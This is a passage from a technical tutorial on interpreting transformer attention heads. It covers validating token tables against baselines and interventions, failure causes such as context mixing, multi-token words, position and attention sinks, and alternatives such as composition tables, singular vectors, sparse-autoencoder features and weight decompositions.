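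The first baseline for a token table is the tables of other heads in the same model. The second is a prediction from distance alone, which gives each position the head's average weight at that distance. A table that predicts no better than this second baseline adds nothing to it.

A table that beats both baselines may still make correct predictions for the wrong reason. If "Jordan" nearly always follows "Michael" in the sample, a head that responds to the full name will seem to confirm the table's entry for "Jordan", and ruling this out requires an intervention.

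### Replacing one input at a time

In the second test, the analyst replaces the residual vectors that the head reads at the key positions with the table's token vectors, keeps the real queries, and recomputes the attention. Then the analyst restores the keys and replaces the queries.

With the real inputs written as e_q + c_q and e_k + c_k, replacing the keys removes both score terms that contain c_k, and replacing the queries removes both that contain c_q. Replacing both sides leaves only the table entry. If the analyst holds each σ fixed, the four scores also give the term in which the two contexts interact:

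`c_q^T W_QK c_k / sqrt(d_head) = full − keys replaced − queries replaced + both replaced`

As an invented example, suppose a head scores "love" 6 points above "fair" with its real inputs. Replacing the keys reduces the gap to 5 points, replacing the queries reduces it to 2, and replacing both reduces it to 1.5. Then 1.5 points come from the two tokens, 3.5 from context at the query position acting on the key tokens, 0.5 from context at the key positions, and 0.5 from the interaction. The replacement key vectors are nearly good enough, but the replacement query vector is poor. A test that only replaced the queries and keys together would show that the table accounts for 1.5 of the 6 points, but not which replacement was responsible for the loss.

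If attention becomes too sharp because the replacement vector is too long, the analyst can project the real input onto the token vector instead, as in the tests of head 10.7.

This test needs two comparisons. The first inserts the vector of an unrelated token of similar frequency. If attention barely changes, the head isn't responding to the token's identity. The second inserts the head's real input from a different passage that contains the same token. If attention changes a lot, context matters, and no single vector per token is likely to work well.

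The replacement test measures attention, not its effect on the model's prediction. A drop in weight from 0.3 to 0.2 may change the prediction a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the head moves from that position.

### Running the model with the table's attention

For the third test, the model runs normally except that this head's attention weights come from the softmax of the table scores, including any position terms. The analyst compares the resulting next-token predictions with the original ones, using both KL divergence and loss. The head keeps its real values, so any difference comes from the attention weights. A second run can also replace the values with token vectors. Neither run tests the direct path to the output, because the later layers still run normally.

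A small divergence means little by itself, since many heads can be removed from a model without much harm. The score should therefore be measured relative to ablation, as it was for head 10.7.

Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with programs, starting with the heads the programs matched best. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in each of three models, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by as little as 16 percent on average. Replacing 30 to 40 percent of the heads did not significantly hurt performance on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

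Deleting the heads often did no more damage than replacing them with programs. GPT-2's benchmark scores were nearly the same either way until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced, and TinyLlama's until about a third had. TinyLlama's perplexity was also no better with the programs until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the best-matched heads mostly attend to the first token and can be removed with little effect. The programs' advantage over deletion came from the heads replaced later.

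Giving heads programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, far more than deleting heads did. A wrong attention pattern adds misleading information, which deleting a head does not. Another head's table is therefore easy to beat, so a head's own table also has to do better than deletion.

A table that passes this test can stand in for the head's attention on the sampled text. It may still fail on other text.

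### Repeating the tests on unfamiliar text

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) simplifies attention heads and checks whether they still match the originals on new kinds of input. The first models were two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. A head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open.

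They collected this head's queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and simplified the model by keeping only the directions along which these varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose nesting pattern had occurred in training. On unfamiliar nesting patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. With eight directions, the simplified model failed at some nesting depths just beyond the training range where the original was still correct.

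Another simplification errs in the opposite direction, by overestimating the model. It gives all the attention to the highest-scoring key and needs no data. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplification did slightly better.

The same happened in small models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in the other languages.

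A token table is a simplification too. Tables that use average activations, measured values of σ or fitted scales depend directly on the sampled text. A table computed from weights alone does not, but the result for one-hot attention shows that a simplification made without data can also fail on new inputs.

The analyst should therefore repeat the third test on text that wasn't used to form the hypothesis, such as code, another language, much longer passages or repeated random tokens. The ablation baseline must also come from the new text, because the head may matter more or less there. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reproduces an example of a head in Llama 2-7B that it describes as active or dormant depending on the input. The head has varied attention patterns on code, but on Wikipedia text it attends almost entirely to the first position. An analyst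 who tested it only on Wikipedia would learn almost nothing about its table.

### Earlier attention has mixed in other tokens

The most general cause of a table's failure is that the residual stream at a position no longer represents only the token there. The same pair of tokens then gets very different scores in different passages, especially in later layers. To test for this cause, the analyst reruns the same passages with attention in the earlier layers restricted in the same way as for computing the context-free residual state. If the head's scores now match the table, information from other tokens caused the failure. Lifting the restriction one layer at a time shows where that information enters.

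Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how deep into a model a word's identity remains readable, using 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to recover the word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. It fell most in BERT-type models and least in decoders with more than 5 billion parameters. Among the languages tested, Turkish had the largest drop, from 0.95 to 0.25. Grammatical features such as tense and number stayed readable throughout.

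As a control, Li and Subramani trained the same classifier to predict a random label for each distinct word form. It did about as well as it had on dictionary forms, so they attribute most of the early accuracy to surface features, not to knowledge of how forms are related. This limitation matters less for token tables, which need only the surface form. The later decline in accuracy is more relevant, although predicting thousands of words is hard and rare words caused many of the errors.

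They also compared the residual stream with the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 for the attention outputs. One would expect this gap if attention mainly brings in context while the stream preserves the token.

Hidden states retain the information about which tokens were in the input. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a proof that two different inputs almost never lead to the same hidden state, and an algorithm that reconstructs the whole input from the state at its last token. But W_Q and W_K are linear maps, so a head can't run such an algorithm. A token table's accuracy therefore depends on whether the token's identity is available in the directions that the head reads.

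How much context changes a hidden state also depends on the word. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed each of 800 words in the same 128 sentences and compared the word's hidden states across them in ten language models. Words with little specific meaning, such as "he", changed most from sentence to sentence, while more specific words, such as the names of famous people, changed less. A table may therefore be accurate for "Newton" but poor for "he" in the same head, so the analyst should report errors by token type as well as on average.

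The added context isn't random either. Cho and colleagues found that a male name changes the state at a following "he" more than at a following "she". Average token vectors don't necessarily cancel related deviations like these.

Passage length matters too. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. In each layer, the amount rose with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, which happened later in deeper layers. A table for a deep head may therefore pass tests on 20-token prompts but fail on full pages.

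### Words span several tokens

Tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean little on their own. Llama 2 divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". If a head responds to the whole word, its attention will depend on a combination of tokens that has no row or column in the table.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours. For most tokens, the classifiers could still identify the current token through the early layers. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy dropped sharply in these layers for both the current token and the ones before it. The same drop occurred at the last token of multi-token words, but not at earlier tokens of a name, such as "Star". Feucht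 and colleagues suggest that the models overwrite the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

This problem causes errors to cluster at the last pieces of words and names. The analyst can check for it by scoring single-token words, first pieces and last pieces separately. For a sample of affected words, the analyst can then run BOS followed by the whole word and use the state at its last token as the token vector. If this corrects the attention, the original vector lacked information from the rest of the word; otherwise, the cause lies in the wider context.

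In the first layer, a head that joins word fragments should attend from "iens" back to "sap". Kamoda and colleagues note that this attention should switch off for single-token words, which need no joining, but they leave open how GPT-2 does this.

### The head reads what an earlier head wrote

Induction heads are the clearest case of a head that has a precise function but a token table that looks empty. In the text "Michael Jordan ... Michael", an induction head at the second "Michael" attends to "Jordan" and raises its probability as the next token. In "Eddie Jordan ... Michael", "Jordan" doesn't follow an earlier "Michael", so the induction pattern doesn't apply. The query token "Michael" and the key token "Jordan" are the same in both texts, so the table has only one entry for both cases.

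The difference comes from an earlier head that attends to the previous token. At "Jordan", this head writes information about "Michael" in the first text and about "Eddie" in the second. The induction head then compares the current token with this information, so the relevant key is the token *before* the attended one. The forum post *positional kernels of attention heads*, about separating position from content, also gives this preceding token as the natural definition of content for an induction head.

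An uninformative table combined with sharp attention on repeated random tokens strongly suggests this cause, because no ordinary association links random tokens. To confirm it, the analyst replaces the earlier head's output with its average in the induction head's key input, leaving queries, values and all other heads unchanged. Attention to "Jordan" should then drop sharply. Repeating this with other heads from the same earlier layer gives a baseline.

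The remedy is to put the earlier head's output into the table. If W_OV^prev is the value-output matrix of the head that attends to the previous token, the new query-key table is

`E^T W_QK W_OV^prev E / sqrt(d_head)`

The new table's columns represent the token before the attended one, and an induction head should produce a strong diagonal. The product used to compute the table ignores any MLP layers that may process the earlier head's output before it reaches the later head. Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024) write in *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models* that heads in deep models have no exact token-to-token map because of such combinations of heads, MLP layers and normalisation. The new table therefore has to pass the same tests as the old one.

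### Position outweighs content

A table can have the right token scores and still predict attention badly because the head prefers certain distances. *positional kernels of attention heads* separates the two influences by writing each key as a content vector E_i plus a vector P_i that depends only on position. The exponential of a sum is a product, so for a query vector q the attention weight becomes

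`A_i = pos_i × content_i / Σ_j pos_j × content_j`

where content_i is exp(q^T E_i / sqrt(d_head)) and pos_i is the softmax of q^T P_i / sqrt(d_head) over positions. The values pos_i form the **positional kernel**. In the first layer, this is the attention pattern that would result if every position held the same token.

Some kernels in GPT-2 Small cover only the last few tokens, some decay slowly, and some are nearly uniform. They vary little with the query. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend mostly to nearby copies, while head 0.5 attends to copies almost evenly across the text. The kernels reveal this difference, which a strong diagonal would not.

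Suppose, for illustration, that the kernel is 0.2 at the previous token and 0.0001 at a token 200 places back. The distant token then needs a content score 7.6 points higher to get equal attention. When distance matters this much, table scores predict attention well among keys at similar distances but badly across the whole passage. Inserting neutral filler text tests this directly, because it moves a token farther away without changing its table entry.

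In GPT-2's first layer, the analyst can also measure how much of the score comes from position by removing the position terms, as Kamoda and colleagues did. For later layers, the post on positional kernels averages each head's keys at every position over about 500 passages. The average contains P_i plus a content term that is roughly the same at every position, so it cancels in the softmax. This is only a heuristic, because later layers can track positions that depend on the text, such as the number of the current sentence.

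The quantity 1 / Σ pos_i² measures a kernel's width, and equals m for a kernel spread evenly over m tokens. The calculation must exclude the first few positions, because many later heads attend to them when inactive. GPT-2 Small's induction heads in layer 5 have nearly uniform kernels, so distance is unlikely to be the main reason their token tables fail.

### Competition and attention to the first token

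Two keys with equal table scores can receive different weights in different passages, because the softmax denominator includes every other token. The analyst can separate this effect from errors in the table by comparing two keys in the same passage. The denominator cancels in the ratio of their weights:

`log(A_j / A_k) = score_j − score_k`

If these log ratios match the table but the weights don't, the scores are right and competition explains the rest.

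The first token is often the strongest competitor for a head's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues measured this in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average and 83 percent in one layer. The head usually moves very little information from this token, so attention to it reduces the head's output.

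*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the first token as a gate. The weight left for all the other tokens is

`1 − A_0 = sigmoid( log Σ_{j>0} exp(score_j) − score_0 )`

Suppose the first token scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0. The gate is almost closed, and the 20 tokens together get 5 percent of the attention. If one more token scores 7, it gets 72 percent. If the passage had 1,000 zero-scoring tokens instead of 20, that token would get only 44 percent.

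Repeating a token also changes the result. If a token scores 4 and the first token scores 6, one copy gets about 12 percent of the attention, and four copies together get about 35 percent. A head can therefore respond to how often a word appears. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found an example in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where part of a head's output tends to grow as "games" is repeated.

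They also looked for distractors, which are tokens that draw attention away from the token that would normally trigger an output. One pattern responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but the response weakens if "twitter" is also present. Across the patterns they studied, 5 to 25 percent of the examples containing the triggering pair also contained a distractor. When they inserted one to four copies of a distractor at the start of a text, each copy lowered the response further. An analyst can test a token table in the same way, by inserting a token with a high score in the query's row and checking whether the other weights fall as the softmax predicts.

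A table can predict weights without the full text only if the denominators vary within limits. For some heads they are fairly stable. A head with a broad kernel sums over many tokens, so unusual ones tend to average out. If the content factors are independent and their standard deviation equals their mean, the denominator's standard deviation is about 14 percent of its mean for a kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens, and 45 percent for one spread over 5.

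*positional kernels of attention heads* reports this kind of stability for several first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small, on web text and well-known books. Heads with narrow kernels were less stable. Among heads with broad kernels, the least stable were 0.6 and 0.8, which favour keywords. For these two, an earlier version of the post gave the error from using a fixed denominator as up to 25 percent on prose with a typical number of keywords.

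These denominators depend on which tokens usually occur together, so they can't be computed from the weights alone. The post measures them once on a calibration text and then works from the weights. Measuring them on one text for the query " the" was enough to find neurons that respond to topics unrelated to that text, including one that separates British from American spelling. The median softmax sums used to combine the two token tables also depend on the text they are measured on, so code and prose need separate medians.

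### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same token pair gets different scores in different passages, especially in later layers | Earlier attention has mixed in other tokens | Use context-free residual states, and report errors by token type and passage length |
| Errors cluster at the last pieces of words and names | The head responds to the whole word | Run the whole word after BOS and use the state at its last token |
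| The table looks random, but attention is sharp on repeated random tokens | The head reads an earlier head's output | Build the keys from that head's W_OV and the token vectors |
| Scores predict attention only among keys at similar distances | Position outweighs content | Add the position terms or the positional kernel |
| Log ratios of weights match the table, but the weights don't | Other tokens compete in the softmax | Calibrate the denominator on each kind of text |
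| Nearly all attention goes to the first token | The head is inactive on this text | Test on text that activates the head, and report the first token's weight separately |
| The table's attention works no worse than the original, but neither does ablation | The head contributes little on this text | Choose passages where ablation changes the predictions |
| The table passes on the original sample and fails elsewhere | The hypothesis or a fitted quantity depends on the sample | Refit on varied text, or limit the claim to the kind of text tested |

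## Replacing tokens with directions, features or weight components

Some heads respond to something that no single token expresses, such as the token before the attended one, or the fact that an answer is correct. For these heads, the analyst can still compute the attention score, but with directions, features or weight components in place of tokens on the query and key sides.

This is possible because the score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query vector and linear in the key vector. If the residual vector q is a sum of parts p_a, and k is a sum of parts r_b, then

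`q^T W_QK k = Σ_a Σ_b p_a^T W_QK r_b`

apart from normalisation and the division by sqrt(d_head). A token table keeps one part on each side, the token vector. The parts can also be the outputs of earlier heads or features learned from data. Alternatively, the analyst can leave the vectors whole and split W_QK.

### Composition tables

A composition table inserts an earlier head's value-output matrix between the token vectors and W_QK. With W_OV^a and W_OV^b for two earlier heads, there are three forms:

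```
keys:     E^T W_QK (W_OV^a E)
queries:  (W_OV^a E)^T W_QK E
both:     (W_OV^a E)^T W_QK (W_OV^b E)
```

The first is the remedy for a standard induction head, where the earlier head supplies the token before the attended one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also describes a second mechanism in GPT-2, which works through the queries and uses positions. An earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and copies that copy's position vector into the current position. The induction head then attends one place further on. The right table for this mechanism replaces the token vectors with the matrix P of position vectors:

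`(W_OV^a P)^T W_QK P`

Its high entries should lie one step off the diagonal. A composition table over tokens could look empty for the same two heads.

In some models, both sides of the attention score depend on an earlier head. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Every masked position has the same token embedding, so the embedding carries no information about which token an induction head should match. The paper splits the score by source, and the largest contribution on both sides comes from a first-layer head that attends to a neighbouring token.

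The same work shows that small samples can mislead. On 26 random tokens, one induction head's value-output table had a clear diagonal, but over the full vocabulary, only about one token in five received the largest boost of any token when the head attended to it.

Choosing the earlier head is harder than computing the table. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small reads a sum of 67 parts: 60 head outputs, five MLP outputs, the token embedding and the position vector. Its score for one pair of positions therefore has 67 × 67, or 4,489, terms. Elhage and colleagues narrow the search with a composition score, which for the keys is

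`‖W_QK W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)`

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* points out that a few large directions can dominate this score. It proposes measuring only how much the two heads' subspaces overlap. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. They therefore disagree about the connections that an analyst would examine first, and a high value on either is only a reason to build the table and test it.

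Composition tables need no data, and analysts have tested some of the connections behind them, such as the one from the name movers to head 10.7. But each table covers a single route with no MLP layers in it, and assumes that the earlier head puts all its attention on one token.

### Singular vectors of W_QK

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms. For a head's query-key matrix, it gives

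`W_QK = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_r^T`

where each u_r is a direction on the query side, v_r is its partner on the key side, and σ_r is a strength that is never negative. The directions on each side are perpendicular to one another. The attention score becomes

`q^T W_QK k = Σ_r σ_r (u_r^T q)(v_r^T k)`

A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 such terms. To see how a pair of directions relates to tokens, the analyst can list the tokens whose vectors have the largest products with u_r and v_r. The analyst needs two lists for each direction, one for the most positive products and one for the most negative, because two negative products also multiply to a positive contribution.

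In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) applied this to real residual vectors in GPT-2 Small, with biases included. For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. If the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four sum to zero, so the signal is 9 and 5, which add up to the full score of 14.

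The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. This also held on general text. The sparsity came from how the inputs lined up with the directions, since the important terms were not simply those with the largest σ_r. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one pair of directions, and that pair describes the head much more briefly than a token table would. Head 3.0, the duplicate-token head, used many pairs, as expected for a head that has to compare whole token identities, and a token table is a natural description of it.

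Franco and Crovella then looked for earlier heads that wrote along these directions. They worked backwards through the model from the three name movers, using 256 sentences about two people. When they kept only the most frequent connections, about half of the heads they found belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by intervention. These heads made up 69 percent of that circuit.

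They also tested the connections directly. Removing a signal usually made the model worse at choosing the right name, and doubling it made the model better. These interventions changed the residual vectors only slightly, with a cosine similarity before and after that was generally above 0.999. The method kept only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

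### Why a singular vector might match a concept

Singular vectors are a mathematical property of the weights, so they may not correspond to anything meaningful. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied whether they do in a small artificial model whose features, the vectors that stand for concepts, are known. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors paired with it pointed along the two features.

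They also proved a general version for a head with one such pair. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, each singular vector matches its feature exactly. If the features are correlated, each singular vector is the feature multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that describes the correlations, so it may point in a different direction from the feature.

With several pairs of features, singular vectors can match the features only if the features are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, training made the features in the 20 relevant pairs nearly perpendicular. In a real language model, many heads read the same residual stream, and the features can't be perpendicular for all of them at once. Singular vectors are therefore good candidates for what a head detects, but each one needs checking.

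### From directions to signals

Knowing which directions matter doesn't tell the analyst which earlier component wrote along them. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed their tracing method further to answer this, and its successor, ACC++, does so more precisely. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, split the query vector by both component and direction. If component m adds o_m to the residual stream at the query position, its contribution through direction r to the score for key k is

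`(u_r^T o_m) σ_r (v_r^T k)`

Summing over all components and directions gives the exact score before softmax. The same works on the key side. ACC++ then estimates how much each contribution affects the attention weight after softmax, and removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. Unlike a list of scores alone, this accounts for competing tokens.

For Gemma 2 2B on sentences about two people, the older method produced graphs with an average of 7,086 connections, and ACC++ reduced this to 215. In GPT-2 Small, the number fell from 639 to 154. Most of the remaining signals used only one direction. Removing groups of these signals often changed the model's performance on the task but changed the residual stream little.

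The researchers had a language model describe each signal based on the texts that activated it most. They then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. Passing shows that a description is better than chance, which is a low standard for an account of what a head does.

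ACC++ also revealed differences that a single table for a head would not show. Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small copied the right name whichever order the two names came in, but it received markedly different signals in each case. When the recipient came second, the signal was labelled "second item in a parallel pair", but when it came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

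ACC++ does not trace signals through MLP layers. In a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, MLP 17 of Gemma 2 2B wrote a signal that directed a later head toward geographic associations. ACC++ identified the signal but did not show why the MLP layer produced it. The method also relies on a rule of thumb for its attention-weight threshold.

### Heads as channels

Cho and colleagues extended the decomposition to the value-output matrix. They write it as

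`W_OV = Σ_s ω_s o_s v'_s^T`

where v'_s is a direction that the head reads at the attended position, o_s is the direction that it writes, and ω_s is the strength. They describe a head as a channel with two gates. The query and key must first activate a matching pair of directions in W_QK. The attended token must also have a large component along one of the v'_s, or the head will write little even with high attention.

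Descriptions were generated for the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, the second query direction responded to festivals and the second key direction to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" and copied information related to Halloween. Setting the second singular value of W_QK to zero weakened this attention. The head also had directions related to places, so calling it a "Halloween head" would describe only part of it.

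The descriptions are weaker evidence than this intervention. Many scored highly at predicting which texts activate a direction, but Cho and colleagues note that the same labelling method can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Many singular vectors scored zero. Some may represent something more abstract than a list of words, and a single concept may need several directions.

### Tables of learned features

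A sparse autoencoder avoids the requirement that directions be perpendicular. It is a small network, trained on a model's residual vectors, that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, represents one concept. The residual vector becomes

`x = Σ_f a_f d_f + b + ε`

where d_f is a feature's direction, a_f is how active it is, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The attention score is then

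`q^T W_QK k = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (d_f^T W_QK d_g) + terms containing b or ε`

Here a_f is measured at the query position and a_g at the key position. The bracket doesn't depend on the text, so the analyst can compute it for every pair of features. This gives D^T W_QK D, a feature-by-feature table in which D replaces the token vectors. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, each head's table has about 268 million entries.

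Such tables have some of the same problems as token tables. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, one query feature for numerical lists occurs in 14 of the 31 strongest pairs of head 0, which suggests that the feature's average is inflating its scores. In head 7, a feature for conditional phrases scores 0.328 with itself, and one for performance metrics scores 0.322 with itself. Their scores with each other are −0.327 and −0.324. Two features at opposite ends of one direction would produce this pattern, so the four entries may reflect one fact about the head. These tables also ignore rotary embedding.

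*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives a reason to prefer features over tokens in the middle of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers corresponded to groups of similar input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the layers. Features that corresponded to output tokens were rare in early layers and became common near the end. Across Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2, features took part in attention most strongly in the middle layers, where fewer of Llama's features corresponded to input tokens than in the early layers.

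Feature interactions may also be sparse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once, and precomputes the query-key coefficient for every pair of features. In one example text, a single pair interacted much more strongly than any other active pair. If this is typical, an analyst would need to read only a small fraction of the coefficients.

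Training a dictionary takes far more compute than a singular value decomposition, and different dictionaries give different tables. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds low-dimensional query-key subspaces without training autoencoders or probes.

### Query-key attributions

A static feature table doesn't show which features are active in a given text. Multiplying each entry by the activations of its two features gives query-key attributions, which show how much each pair of features contributed to one attention score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) computed these for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

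One prompt mentioned visits to an Aunt Sally and broke off just after a second "Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". The heads that attended to "Sally" gave more attention to any name and also to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only in the attention computation of a chosen set of heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

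They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, a form of self-repair.

In another prompt, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, and the relevant heads attended to the position with a "correct answer" feature. No fixed entry for "1945" in a token table could represent this rule, because "1945" is the correct answer to this question but not to most others. Moving the feature to another option changed the model's choice.

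Kamath and colleagues also found pairs of heads that check whether a statement is plausible. When the statement was that a banana is yellow, features for "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in one group of heads and lowered it in another. With "red" instead of "yellow", the effects were reversed. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

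To find out what a head does with its attention, they used a similar formula for its output. If d_s is an active feature at the attended position and d_t is a feature at the current position in the next layer, head h contributes

`a_s a_t (d_t^T W_OV^h d_s) A^h`

to the connection between them, where A^h is the attention weight. This is the value-output table with features on both sides, applied to one text.

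The attributions add up to the score only if the analyst includes the constant and the autoencoder's error. In the World War II example, error terms prevented the researchers from working out how the model had computed "correct answer". Each attribution also explains only one score, so it can miss why a head attends to a token, since the reason may be that other tokens have low scores. Kamath and colleagues could inspect those scores but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

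### Explaining an example without finding the rule

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad sample of text and found that attributions can make sense in every example yet fail to capture the rule a head follows. One head joins the pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the following digits, which suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

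A token table could help here. The head is in an early layer and responds to specific tokens, so the column for "1" would list its score with every three-digit ending, including those that appeared in no example. The table would combine three behaviours, because the same head also joined other split words and attended from one line break to an earlier one.

Tokens describe a second head much less well. In sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the head attended from the country most to the one foreign city in 98 percent of 185 cases. In ordinary text, it also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The feature pair with the highest attribution was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copied the Zambia feature to the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory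 Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

A feature table has the relevant entry, which a token table lacks, but the analyst has to run the model to learn that the Zambia feature is active at "a". Even with features, Luger and colleagues could explain only part of what this head does in ordinary text.

### Splitting the weights across heads

Composition tables, singular vectors and features all describe heads one at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the weights of a whole attention layer into pieces that can span several heads. It does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

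For the query and key matrices of head h, the split is

```
W_Q^h = Σ_c w_c^h r_c^T
W_K^h = Σ_d w_d^h r_d^T
```

Each piece reads from the residual stream along one direction r, shared by all heads, and has a vector w^h for each head that determines what it adds to that head's queries or keys. The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed on any input. The model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible.

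With rotary embedding, the score that head h gives to a token τ positions back is

`Σ_c Σ_d (r_c^T x_i) ((w_c^h)^T R_τ w_d^h) (r_d^T x_j)`

before division by sqrt(d_head). The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. Bushnaq and colleagues scale it by the lengths of r_c and r_d to get the **static interaction strength** of two pieces. Its sign also needs one measurement from data, because each piece may usually have a positive or a negative activation. The **data-dependent interaction strength** is the full product for a particular pair of positions. Summed over all pairs of pieces, it gives the attention score, provided that the sum includes the small part of the weights that the pieces don't reproduce.

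The second layer (layer 1) used only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so each head's static table at a given distance has 720 entries, compared with billions in a token table. Many pieces had a recognisable role. For example, one key piece responded to "it", and one query piece responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems".

The pieces may also be more stable than learned features. With between half and four times its usual capacity, the method always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces across the model. Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate MLP layers, used more features as their capacity grew, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. A feature table can therefore change with dictionary size even when the model does not.

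### Previous-token attention in several heads

The model's head L1H1 puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so by the usual standard it is the layer's previous-token head. Most other heads in the layer also give that token substantial attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which were needed on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens respectively. The static interaction between the two pieces was strongest at short distances, in L1H1 and in other heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

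Because the two pieces are almost always active, their interaction hardly depends on which tokens are present and acts much like a term for position. A different key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, interacts with the same query piece at longer distances. This second interaction lets several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, each over its own range.

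The researchers compared what each head reads from the tokens it attends to and found mostly separate subspaces. This suggests that the heads move different information from the previous token, though the results differed only slightly from those for random matrices.

A month later, Luger and colleagues reported no confirmed example of an attention feature spread over several heads in a real large language model. This is compatible with Bushnaq and colleagues' finding, because Luger and colleagues were asking for a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and appears only when several are viewed together, whereas previous-token attention is easy to see in L1H1 alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also studied just one small model, and their clearest example depends mainly on position. It is still unknown whether heads share content-based behaviours to the same extent in larger models.

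### What this means for a table of one head

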